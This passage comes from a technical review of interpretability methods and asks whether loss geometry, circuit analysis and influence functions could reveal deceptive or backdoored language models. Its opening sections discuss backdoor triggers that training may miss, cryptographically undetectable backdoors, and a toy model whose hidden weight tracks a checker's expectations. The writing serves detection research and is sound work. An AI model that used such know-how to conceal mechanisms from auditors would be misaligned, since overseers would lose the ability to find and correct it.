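Nothing guarantees that the average disagreement will be so low. To succeed against every attacker, even a defender with unlimited computing power needs ε to be small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the available functions can assign every possible combination of answers. ARC says that d is similar to the number of weights for a neural network, so for a model with a billion weights, the guarantee covers only triggers much rarer than one in a billion. ARC considers this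 reasonable because training would reveal and remove more common misbehaviour. That makes sense for misbehaviour on the training distribution, but not for triggers that appear only after release. However, learning theory based on VC dimension is known to be pessimistic about neural networks, so the strategy might work on more common triggers than the theorem covers.

The random choice of trigger is a bigger problem for the analogy, because a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its reasoning about whether it was still in training. ARC also worries that deception could be a general strategy that many ways of simplifying a model would favour. Nearby functions might then misbehave on the trigger too, and the defender would see no disagreement between them and the model. Christiano and colleagues still consider sampling nearby functions more promising than training replacements from scratch,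 because new training could recreate the deception.

The defender can also examine how the model reaches its answer on the suspect input. Christiano and colleagues show that this works for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A branch that only one random input in a million reaches must be about 20 questions long, so the defender can flag inputs that end up on unusually long branches. This requires no other inputs and takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues know of few such tests for other kinds of function. Simply looking for rarely used parts can fail, as it does for the formula whose gates are all used often.

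Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient test, static or dynamic, even when the defender can read all the weights. ARC doubts that ordinary training would produce such precise obfuscation, but thinks a less exact kind is plausible. It suggests that records of the training process might help a defender who can't find the trigger in the finished model.

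### Concealed mechanisms that run all the time

An active mechanism runs on ordinary inputs, so it can affect the losses on a probe set that contains no triggers. Jesse Hoogland of the research nonprofit Timaeus suggested in *Embryology of AI*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that two algorithms may have different loss geometry even if they look identical on the training data. Murfet and Troiani's results support this for Turing machines, but it remains a hope for trained networks.

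A toy example shows how subtle the difference might be. An honest calculator uses one weight, u, for addition and another, v, for subtraction, with losses of u² and v². A second calculator has an extra weight, s, for its guess about what a checker expects. The guess affects both tasks, so the losses are (u + s)² and (v + s)². Both calculators answer perfectly when all their weights are zero, and both have an LLC of 1.

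The covariances do differ. In the honest calculator, the losses on addition and subtraction vary independently. In the second calculator, both losses depend on s, and their correlation is 0.04 when nβ and γ are equal. When nβ is ten times γ, the correlation falls to 0.001, because the data fix u + s and v + s so firmly that u and v have to offset any change in s. With 2,000 independent draws, the random error in a correlation is about 0.02, so the investigator could barely detect a correlation of 0.04 and would miss one of 0.001.

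To find a difference like this, investigators have to vary the weights that carry the mechanism, which a sampler restricted to attention weights might not do. They also have to compare the model with an honest model of the same design, using the same data and sampler settings. The difference has to be larger than the differences between honest models.

Honest models can differ a good deal in their mechanisms. A study by He and colleagues followed one language model through training and counted how many attention heads it needed to carry the answer on a task. In the second half of training, the number went from two to three and back to two while accuracy stayed about the same. An auditor who compared a two-head checkpoint with a three-head one would have found a real change in mechanism that had nothing to do with deception.

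Even a reliable difference between two models wouldn't show which one was deceptive. In the second calculator, s might just as easily be a weight for reading digits, which an honest program could also use for both tasks. Comparing the models' LLCs wouldn't identify the deceptive one either. A hidden aim might need extra machinery, which would raise the LLC, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that a misaligned solution could be simpler than the intended one, because human values involve many exceptions and a shortcut that ignores them can still fit most of the training data.

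To find out what s does, an investigator could give the calculator a checker that marks 5 as the right answer to 2 + 2. If the calculator's answer changes to 5, that is good evidence that it was following the checker. The geometry might suggest such an experiment, but the evidence of deception would come from the changed answer.

### More than one explanation of the same network

A supporter of loss-based methods can point out that studying a network's internal parts doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to try every circuit (a subset of the units and connections).

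Researchers found 85 circuits in a neural network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible. The researchers also took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for each in the network by changing its internal values. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in several places.

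The problem got worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict or control the network. But that standard is enough for detecting deception only if the competing explanations agree about untested inputs.

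Something similar happens in pretrained language models, which are far larger than these networks. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested models on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz replaced the activity of 12 neurons with their activity on the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases across three models. In 17 of those 28, either of two groups that shared no neurons was enough to cause the switch. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident before the replacement, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results.

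Different circuits may still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. The circuits' connections varied with how common the tokens were. But connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected separate mechanisms in small transformers trained to use two different rules.

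On this evidence, some of the apparent variety comes from the search for circuits rather than from the model. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so Bayat Makou and colleagues' result may not hold for other tasks or search methods.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an explanation without choosing one. They alter the parts of each model that don't affect the task, then compare the models' internal representations. They tried this on transformers they had built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the transformers' algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. The average similarity score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting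 and counting groups.

An auditor could use a test like this to compare a suspect model with a trusted one. But a dormant mechanism doesn't affect the task, so the procedure would treat it as one of the parts that are free to vary.

Some claims about mechanisms don't need a unique explanation. A study by He and colleagues tested claims of the form "at least one set of up to k attention heads carries the answer", which stay true however many such sets there are. In seven language models, the study established 220 of 223 claims about circuits and a mechanism for refusing requests. An auditor who finds a hidden mechanism can make a claim of this kind. Showing that a model has no hidden mechanism is much harder, because the auditor has to rule out every possible one, including those with triggers that nobody has thought to test.

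## Comparisons with mechanisms found by other means

A method that infers structure from the loss is easiest to trust if it gives the right answer in cases where researchers already know it. Researchers who train a small network on arithmetic choose its tasks, so they know at least which inputs should be grouped together. In larger models, most comparisons use a substitute for the mechanism, such as a classification of English nouns or the results of another interpretability method. Only one of the studies below compares loss geometry with a circuit that researchers had already established by intervening on a pretrained language model.

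### Two kinds of arithmetic

Adam and colleagues tested the loss kernel on a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. The loss kernel measures whether the losses on two inputs rise and fall together as the weights change. Modulo 97, numbers wrap around after 96, so 90 + 10 is 3, and 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The researchers gave each operation its own tokens to encourage the network to develop separate mechanisms. If those mechanisms share no weights, the losses on the two tasks should have zero covariance.

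The researchers computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, half addition and half division. Covariances between the two tasks fell in a narrow range around zero, while those within a task were much larger. UMAP, a technique that draws a map with similar items near each other, put addition and division in separate clusters. It also set apart the few division problems that divide zero by another number. Their answer is always zero, so the network can presumably get them right without dividing.

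The paper also reports a separation score of 0.931, which is based on the average rise in each problem's loss when the weights move, not on the kernel. The researchers used principal component analysis to reduce these averages to one number per problem. The score means that a random problem of one kind had a higher number than a random problem of the other kind 93.1% of the time.

Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the transformer well enough to say whether addition and division really use different weights. The experiment therefore shows that the kernel can recover two tasks, but not that it can recover two mechanisms. The separate tokens also make the tasks easier to tell apart, because the weights that turn tokens into internal vectors are separate by design, even if the tasks share the layers in between. A harder test would give both tasks the same tokens and use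 a network whose mechanisms someone had already traced.

### A map of photographs

Adam and colleagues then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, where a fox terrier is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. On a map of 10,000 photographs, animals were separate from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs, birds and insects formed their own regions.

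For each photograph, the researchers took the 30 others whose losses correlated most with its own. They divided the rate at which these neighbours shared a WordNet category by the rate for random pairs. Neighbours shared categories more often than random pairs did, and the ratio was higher for more specific categories.

This result is harder to interpret because, as the paper's appendices show, inputs with the same label can have correlated losses for a trivial reason. Each label has its own output weights, so noise in those weights changes the losses of all its examples together. Adam and colleagues could recover the labels perfectly by running the sampler for ten steps on an untrained model. They therefore removed links between photographs with the same label before drawing the map.

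The neighbours also depend on the localization strength γ, which controls how close the sampled weights stay to the trained ones. At a γ of 100, photographs tended to have neighbours of a similar colour. At 1,300, colour mattered much less and WordNet categories mattered more. Kernels computed at high values of γ closely resembled each other, which is reassuring. But an investigator who chose γ because the map looked like WordNet could no longer use WordNet to check the map. The neighbours at low γ aren't necessarily wrong, since an image network may well use colour.

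In one experiment, the researchers gave 1,000 of Inception-v1's training photographs wrong labels, so they knew which examples the network had to memorise. The losses on these photographs varied about twice as much under sampling as the losses on normal ones (2.138 against 1.112), and this variance separated the two groups with a score of 0.958, on the same scale as the 0.931 above. This is good evidence that loss geometry can reveal memorised examples, though it doesn't reveal how the network stores them.

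### Sudden improvements inside a smooth loss curve

The kernel describes one set of weights, whereas *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for structure in how the loss falls during training. It argues that a model often learns a skill suddenly, but the usual loss curve hides this by averaging over examples. If some examples improve abruptly at step 1,000, others at 1,200 and others at 1,400, the average may decline quite smoothly.

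Plotting a separate curve for each example recovers some of these moments. But one example may need several skills, and a model may learn two skills at the same time. The researchers therefore also split each example's curve according to the directions in which the weights moved. They call the method POLCA, for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation. It works as follows:

1. At each saved checkpoint, find the directions in which the average loss curves most sharply, which are the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian. Skip anything that earlier checkpoints already cover, and add the rest to a list.
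2. For each example, each direction and each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, multiply the slope of the example's loss along that direction by the distance the weights moved along it. Add a correction for curvature.
3. Drop directions along which the average loss rose over the whole of training, since these mostly reflect weights swinging back and forth.
4. Add up the changes over time to get one curve per example for each direction. Within each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

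Suppose that between two checkpoints the weights move 0.1 along one direction and 0.3 along another. For one example, the loss has slopes of −2 and −1 along these directions, so the two movements lower it by 0.2 and 0.3. For a second example, the slopes are −5 and 0, so the first movement causes the whole drop of 0.5. The ordinary loss curves show the same drop for both examples, but POLCA shows how much each movement contributed.

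The researchers define the start of a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most. They count a breakthrough as hidden if it comes after the ordinary loss curve has flattened.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a model that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Groups based on ordinary loss curves corresponded to digit positions. POLCA found those groups and also recovered the skill of carrying a digit. They also report interpretable groups in English text.

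The result is encouraging because the carry is the variable that distinguishes the addition algorithm from the lookup table in the earlier example. However, the comparison is with a property of the sums that anyone can work out from their digits. It shows that the model improved on sums with carries at similar times and through similar movements of its weights. That could happen in a network with no internal carry for an investigator to set to 1, and only an intervention would show whether this model has one. The method also assumes that a skill corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of weights. The researchers concede that this may not hold throughout training, but they cite evidence that such directions are often meaningful.

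### Tokens that draw the same response

The clearest comparison between susceptibilities (the responses of components to small shifts in the data) and a known mechanism comes from Baker and colleagues' transformer with three million weights. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that an analysis of the response matrix linked repeated patterns in the text to the induction heads that continue them. Researchers can identify induction heads independently, by where they attend, so this was a real test. But a single pattern dominates that matrix, as described earlier, so anything else that distinguishes the induction heads must be in the last few per cent of the variation.

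Gordon and colleagues looked for finer structure in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They sampled 780,000 tokens in context from 13 kinds of text, including computer code, legal documents and scientific papers. For each token, they computed a list of susceptibilities, one per attention head. They subtracted the response common to all tokens, which would otherwise have hidden the differences, and linked each token to its nearest neighbours.

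They then searched for groups with low conductance, which is the share of a group's links that lead outside it. If a group's members have 1,000 link ends in total and 100 of these lead outside the group, its conductance is 0.1. A random group has a conductance close to 1. They started from one token, ranked the others by how closely they were connected to it, and cut the ranking where conductance was lowest. They removed the tokens in that group and repeated the search, eventually finding 510 clusters. One had 7,071 tokens, all or mostly prepositions, and another had 60 dashes.

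Many clusters depend on what a token does in its context:

| Token | Where it occurs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| * | Multiplication, or italics in formatted text | Separate clusters |
| ( | Before a function's argument, or before an option such as "(a)" | Separate clusters |
| h, u, y, o, w | As variables after a multiplication sign | One cluster |
| will, must, should, would | After a subject | One cluster |

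A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the cluster descriptions, and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described more than 90% of their tokens.

Gordon and colleagues also explain why clusters should form. They break the statistics of text down into patterns, such as the tendency of a capital letter or a new line to follow a full stop. Apart from a constant, a token's list of susceptibilities is a weighted sum of the model's responses to these patterns, and the weights depend only on the text. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons will therefore have similar susceptibilities, whichever mechanism the model uses. A cluster is evidence that the model responds to a pattern, but two models could share the cluster and process the pattern differently.

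### Comparing clusters with autoencoder features

Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features are recognisable, such as one that is active on legal citations. Since this method uses activations and susceptibilities come from losses, agreement between them would suggest that the results are not just artifacts of either method.

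A cluster counted as having a match if some feature was unusually active on its tokens and had low activity on tokens from a random selection of other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match.

This result is less impressive if arbitrary groups of tokens would often pass too, since a cluster needs only one suitable feature from a whole dictionary. A cluster of opening brackets, for instance, could match any feature that is active on brackets. The features also came from a different model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M. The criterion could also miss real agreement. Several features are usually active on the same token, while each token belongs to at most one cluster, so Gordon and colleagues don't expect clusters and features to correspond one to one. They caution against reading much into the exact rate.

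Autoencoder features aren't an established mechanism either. Both methods could pick up the same regularities in text without identifying the computation that uses them.

The researchers then tested whether the clusters exist in larger models. They kept the groups of tokens from Pythia-14M, but recomputed the susceptibilities and links with models of 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. In every model the groups had a conductance well below 1, while random groups stayed near 1. The researchers had less success when they searched the larger models from scratch, finding between 241 and 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances become noisier with more heads, and that clusters may be less distinct in a model that responds to more patterns. Because the original groups persisted, there is good evidence that they aren't a quirk of one small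 model. But they would also persist if the clusters mainly reflect the text, since all these models trained on the same data.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues cite studies of small transformers in which estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) marked the stages of learning, and in which a version restricted to single components separated the roles of attention heads with known mechanisms. They made the first such comparison in a pretrained language model, Pythia-1B.

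The researchers chose a task with a known algorithm. In a string of nested brackets such as "( [ ] {", if a closing bracket comes next, it must match the most recent bracket that is still open, which here is the curly one. A program can solve this by keeping a list called a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the end of the list and removes the last entry at each closing bracket. Because they knew this algorithm, the researchers also knew the right value of every variable at every position.

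Pythia-1B is only moderately good at predicting closing brackets. With four types of bracket, it ranked the correct closing bracket first at 59.5% of the positions where one came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

The researchers identified the circuit before they used any geometry. Pythia-1B has 16 layers with eight attention heads and one MLP each, which makes 144 components. They set the output of each component to zero in turn, then restored components to a damaged model until it recovered most of its preference for the right bracket. They used further tests to assign roles to 26 components in five stages. Components in the first stage encode the current token, those in the second update the stack, and those in the third read off the required bracket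 type. In the fourth, an MLP in layer 11 turns this type into a closing bracket, and in the fifth, the last few MLPs adjust the prediction.

To check the account, Ji and colleagues removed the directions that represent the stack from the outputs of the components that update it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, but stayed between 58.4% and 62.6% when they removed the same number of random directions instead. This is strong evidence that the network uses a stack-like variable. The account is incomplete, though. When they reduced the outputs of 24 components to the variables they had named, the model kept about 76% of its preference for the right bracket over a wrong one.

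### From a sum of curvatures to a count of directions

For the geometry, Ji and colleagues changed the weights of one component at a time and measured the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its new ones. The Hessian of this divergence at the trained weights is the Fisher information matrix. It describes how sharply the predictions change in each direction. When the loss is exactly quadratic, the LLC estimate depends on the Fisher matrix alone:

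estimate = ½ Σ τr²μ_i / (1 + τr²μ_i)

Here μ_i is the curvature in direction i, τ is the inverse temperature (written nβ earlier), and r sets how far the weights may spread, with γ = 1/r².

When τr² is 100, three directions with curvatures of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 contribute 0.495, 0.25 and 0.005 to the estimate, for a total of 0.75. When τr² is a million, each contributes about a half, so the total is nearly 1.5 and effectively counts the directions, at a half each. When τr² is very small, the estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, called the Fisher trace.

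In Pythia-1B, the count of directions grew by a factor of about four for each tenfold increase in τr² up to a million, and faster after that. If the directions that matter were clearly separated from the rest, the count would level off once it included them all. The curvatures have no gap between large and small ones, so the number of directions that the data determine depends on the investigator's cutoff.

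### Does the geometry follow the circuit?

At the final checkpoint, components with higher LLC estimates tended to have larger causal effects, meaning that predictions changed more when the researchers removed them. The rank correlation across all 144 components was 0.64, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The correlation was 0.51 among attention heads and 0.80 among MLPs.

Ji and colleagues also used all 154 checkpoints to test whether a component's geometry and its causal effect change at the same time. For each component, they ranked the changes between neighbouring checkpoints and corrected for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation between changes in the Fisher trace and changes in causal effect was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. When they used the values at each checkpoint instead of the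 changes, the corrected correlation was only 0.15.

The 0.51 would be exciting if it meant that geometry can tell an investigator when a particular component takes on its role. Mostly it doesn't. When the researchers replaced each component's causal effect with the median effect across the whole model, the correlation hardly changed:

| Geometric measure | Component's own effect | Median effect of all components | Effect of a random other component |
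|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Count of directions (τr² of a million) | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The Fisher trace carries some information about individual components, since in 82% of cases it matched a component's own effect better than it typically matched another component's effect. But it mainly follows a trend across the model, and it did little better for the 26 circuit components (0.56) than for the other 118 (0.49).

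One reason is that a component's Fisher trace depends on the rest of the network. To divide each change in the trace among its causes, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models with some weights from one checkpoint and some from the next. On average, the component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change. The parts before it, which determine its input, accounted for 35%, and the parts after it, which determine what happens to its output, accounted for 44%.

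The count of directions is more specific to each component, but it tracks causal effect poorly inside the circuit, where it would be most useful. Its correlation with causal effect was only 0.09 there, compared with 0.47 outside. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by having a larger effect along directions that already matter, which raises the trace without adding to the count.

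The gain Fisher has a near-perfect score for a less interesting reason. It measures how much the predictions change when someone scales a component's output slightly up or down. Removing the component amounts to scaling its output to zero, so the effect of the small change naturally predicts the effect of the full one. The measure is still useful because it doesn't require choosing what to put in the component's place. After the researchers corrected for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with causal effect (0.07 for changes).

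### Parts that back each other up

Measuring components one at a time can miss the effect they have together. At training step 32,000, removing all eight attention heads in the first layer lowered the model's preference for the right bracket by 2.80. The effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08, because the other heads could make up for the missing one. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the separate effects added up to 1.33.

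Changes in the heads' summed Fisher traces correlated with changes in their summed individual effects (0.71), but barely with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). Measuring the heads one by one would therefore have missed when the group mattered most. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimate for the heads' joint geometry was 3.90, 6% below the 4.14 sum of their separate estimates. This gap suggests that the heads share directions, but it is small compared with the difference in causal effects.

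Ji and colleagues also tried a measure of how changing one component alters the model's response to changes in another. For 43 pairs from the circuit, the measure's median correlation with the extra effect of removing both components was 0.14 to 0.16 on three fresh sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for 43 comparison pairs. The difference was consistent but small.

### How far standard samplers move the weights

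All these measurements kept the sampled weights in a region where the model still made nearly the same predictions. Ji and colleagues required, among other things, a KL divergence of at most 0.02 and a change in accuracy of at most two percentage points. They found that SGLD, the usual sampler, leaves this region. They ran it on the whole model and on five components, at four checkpoints and with two runs each, which makes 48 runs per setting:

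| Sampler settings | Typical movement, relative to the size of a weight | Runs that ended inside the region | Loss of the whole model on closing brackets (originally 1.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard software settings, small steps | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard software settings, larger steps | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Settings from the team's own earlier sweep | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
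| Very strong pull towards the trained weights | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The noise in each update causes this. After s updates with step size η, the noise has typically moved a weight by about √(ηs). With a step size of 0.00001 and 160 updates, that is 0.04, several times the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. The gradient of the loss barely counters this movement because it is hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the noise at each update.

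In the third row, the loss of 10.56 is close to that of a model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability (10.83), so the samples don't describe the neighbourhood of a working model. In the first row, the loss fell below its starting value because the sampler's gradient steps were in effect training the model on the small set of test strings. The LLC estimates in that row were mostly negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

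Samples that ruin the model can still give a plausible curve over training. If the loss after sampling is about equally bad at every checkpoint, the rise in loss is roughly a constant minus the checkpoint's ordinary loss. A better checkpoint then gets a higher estimate only because its ordinary loss is lower. In the team's earlier sweep, the estimate for the whole model had a correlation of about 0.99 with the negative of its ordinary loss. Much of that correlation came from early training, and assuming a constant loss after sampling fitted the later checkpoints much less well.

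A stronger pull towards the trained weights doesn't solve the problem. γ had to be about 700,000 to keep the typical movement to a twentieth of a weight's size, and at that strength the loss had almost no influence on the samples. Ji and colleagues therefore drew random changes of a chosen size and discarded those that left the region. The LLC estimates for Pythia models described earlier used a γ of 300, which on its own would let each weight spread about 48 times as far as a γ of 700,000 would.

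Earlier results may not all be artefacts, because Ji and colleagues tested only one model, and Gordon and colleagues used a modified sampler that might behave differently. The far-ranging samples also picked up a real change in Pythia-1B. As the model learned to represent the distance to the last open bracket, the SGLD estimates rose too (correlation 0.46 after corrections), while none of the measurements inside the region did. But the correlation disappeared for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so it may come from a shared gradual trend. Studies that use SGLD should at least report how much their samples change the model's predictions.

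### What remains beyond the Fisher information

In addition to curvature, the local learning coefficient (LLC) from singular learning theory reflects directions in which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically. If such directions matter in practice, the LLC could reveal structure that older measures miss.

For small changes to a component of Pythia-1B, the average loss agreed with the quadratic approximation to within 0.04%. Ji and colleagues also estimated the next term, which depends on the fourth power of the size of the change. At a τr² of 10,000, it typically accounted for about 0.03% of the local learning coefficient (LLC) estimate. Within the region where the model still works, the LLC estimate was in effect a count of the directions in which the loss curves. David MacKay described this count in 1992 as the effective number of well-determined parameters.

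The fourth-power term grows quickly with distance, so it matters more for samplers that travel far. It correlated with the SGLD estimates during training (0.50), but was slightly negatively related to components' causal effects (−0.24). The part of the SGLD estimate that goes beyond curvature therefore didn't help identify which components mattered. The measure for pairs goes beyond the Fisher matrix and is the study's best evidence that higher-order geometry carries information about a circuit, but its correlations, given above, were weak.

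These results come from one model, one artificial task and one way of measuring distance between weights. On brackets in natural text, the correlation between LLC estimates and causal effects at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was slightly negative. That sample had only 177 closing brackets, and nobody had identified the circuit for natural text. The correlations also depend on how distance is measured. The main analysis scaled each change to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. When Ji and colleagues instead made changes of the same typical size to every weight, the correlations rose to 0.86 for the artificial strings and 0.56 for natural text. The theory doesn't determine which distance is right for a trained network, so an investigator without a known circuit to compare against couldn't tell which set of LLC estimates to trust.

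## Experiments that retrain models on altered data

An influence score predicts how a model's loss would change if its training data changed. Researchers can test this prediction by altering the data, retraining the model and measuring its loss, without needing to know any of the model's circuits.

### Comparing predictions with retrained models

The most direct way to test a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model, and measure the loss on a query. But this takes a separate training run for every example, and removing one example often changes the loss less than changing the random seed does. Researchers therefore usually leave out many examples at once.

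The standard measure of the accuracy of influence estimates is the linear datamodelling score, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train a new model on each, and record its loss on a query. The predicted loss for a subset is the sum of the influences of its examples, plus a constant. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, which is 1 if they come in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

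Suppose four training examples, A to D, have influences of −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 on a query's loss. Four retrained models might give these (invented) results:

| Subset | Predicted change in loss | Predicted rank | Actual loss | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.8 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B, C | −0.4 | 2 | 1.6 | 3 |
| A, D | −0.3 | 3 | 1.4 | 2 |
| C, D | 0.1 | 4 | 1.9 | 4 |

Two of the four subsets are each one rank off, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 6·2/(4·(4² − 1)) = 0.8. The score depends only on the order, so multiplying every influence by ten would leave it at 0.8. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the predicted changes have the right size.

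Kreer and colleagues used a version of this score to test the Bayesian influence function (BIF), which measures influence by the covariance of losses. Their version ranks the queries within each retrained model and then averages over the models. They compared the BIF with EK-FAC, with GradSim (the plain product of two gradients), and with TRAK, which uses random projections to compress gradients and then corrects them for curvature.

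The researchers' main test used ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million weights, and 47,500 small photographs. They trained 100 new networks on random subsets of the photographs, measured the losses on 10,000 test photographs, and repeated the procedure with five seeds. The BIF and EK-FAC scored about the same, with the BIF slightly ahead when the subsets came from a small part of the data and slightly behind when they came from a large part. Both consistently beat GradSim and TRAK. But the original network had trained for eight passes through its data and the new ones for only one, so the new networks weren't exactly what the original would have been with less data.

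The BIF did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which means training an already trained model further, on random halves of 4,096 passages from Wikipedia. They predicted the losses of 100 such models on 256 other passages:

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF's 0.110 was the best result of a wide search over sampler settings, so it may slightly overstate how well the method works. GradSim ignores curvature and still scored nearly twice as high. Kreer and colleagues attribute the BIF's low score to the difficulty of sampling weights in language models. This is plausible, since Ji and colleagues found that the same kind of sampler strayed far from the trained weights of Pythia-1B. But EK-FAC's score is also low. Its rank correlation of 0.22 accounts for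 only about 5% of the variation in ranks.

The BIF ran much faster than EK-FAC in a benchmark on larger Pythia models, which would have taken too much compute to retrain. Nobody has checked whether the BIF's scores for those models predict the effects of retraining.

### How much of the error is noise

In the image experiment, the scores of the BIF, EK-FAC and GradSim varied substantially between seeds and rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the datamodelling score is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

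Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed most of the randomness. They left one example out of a single update and replayed the rest of the training run with the same batches in the same order. They then compared the change in loss with the prediction of a method that follows the omission through every later update. Earlier versions of this method assume plain gradient descent. Most language models instead train with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients, so Deng and colleagues derived a formula for that. Its rank correlations with the true changes were higher in every setting they tried, including these:

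| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain gradient descent formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

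An influence estimate can be quite accurate when the comparison holds everything else fixed and the formula matches the training procedure. Accuracy falls as the learning rate rises, because the method uses a linear approximation of each update, which is less accurate for larger updates. The errors also accumulate over a long run. For the two language models, using the formula for the wrong optimiser roughly halved the correlation. The BIF and EK-FAC use the final weights and don't represent the optimiser at all. This may cause some of their error in the Pythia-14M test, which also used AdamW.

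This counterfactual is narrower, though, because it concerns only one appearance of an example in one run. The prediction requires gradients from that whole run, and it doesn't predict the result of deleting the example and retraining from scratch with a new seed.

### Taking a rule or a fact out of the corpus

A good rank correlation also leaves open why the influential examples matter. A sentence could lower the loss on "The boy hurt himself" because it contains a reflexive pronoun or because it is about boys. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, designed an experiment in which they knew where a model had learned something:

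1. They chose a property, such as the use of reflexive pronouns, and took the sentences that have it out of the training text.
2. They trained one model on the full text and another, from the same starting weights, on what was left.
3. They kept the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.
4. For each of these items, they ranked training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

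The models followed the design of GPT-2. Those trained on 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens had about 125 million weights, and those trained on 5.6 billion had about 356 million. The text came from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed documents. Two more models, used for the tests of facts, were trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

For grammar, the test items were minimal pairs. For facts, the model had to rank the right answer, such as Warsaw for the capital of Poland, above every other candidate in three different wordings. Sindlinger and colleagues counted only facts whose two names occurred together in at least ten training sentences. The largest models gave these results:

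| Property | Acceptable and unacceptable example | Full model correct | Filtered model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Question words | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |
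| Facts, Common Corpus | | 18.8% | 15.1% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | | 20.5% | 17.3% |

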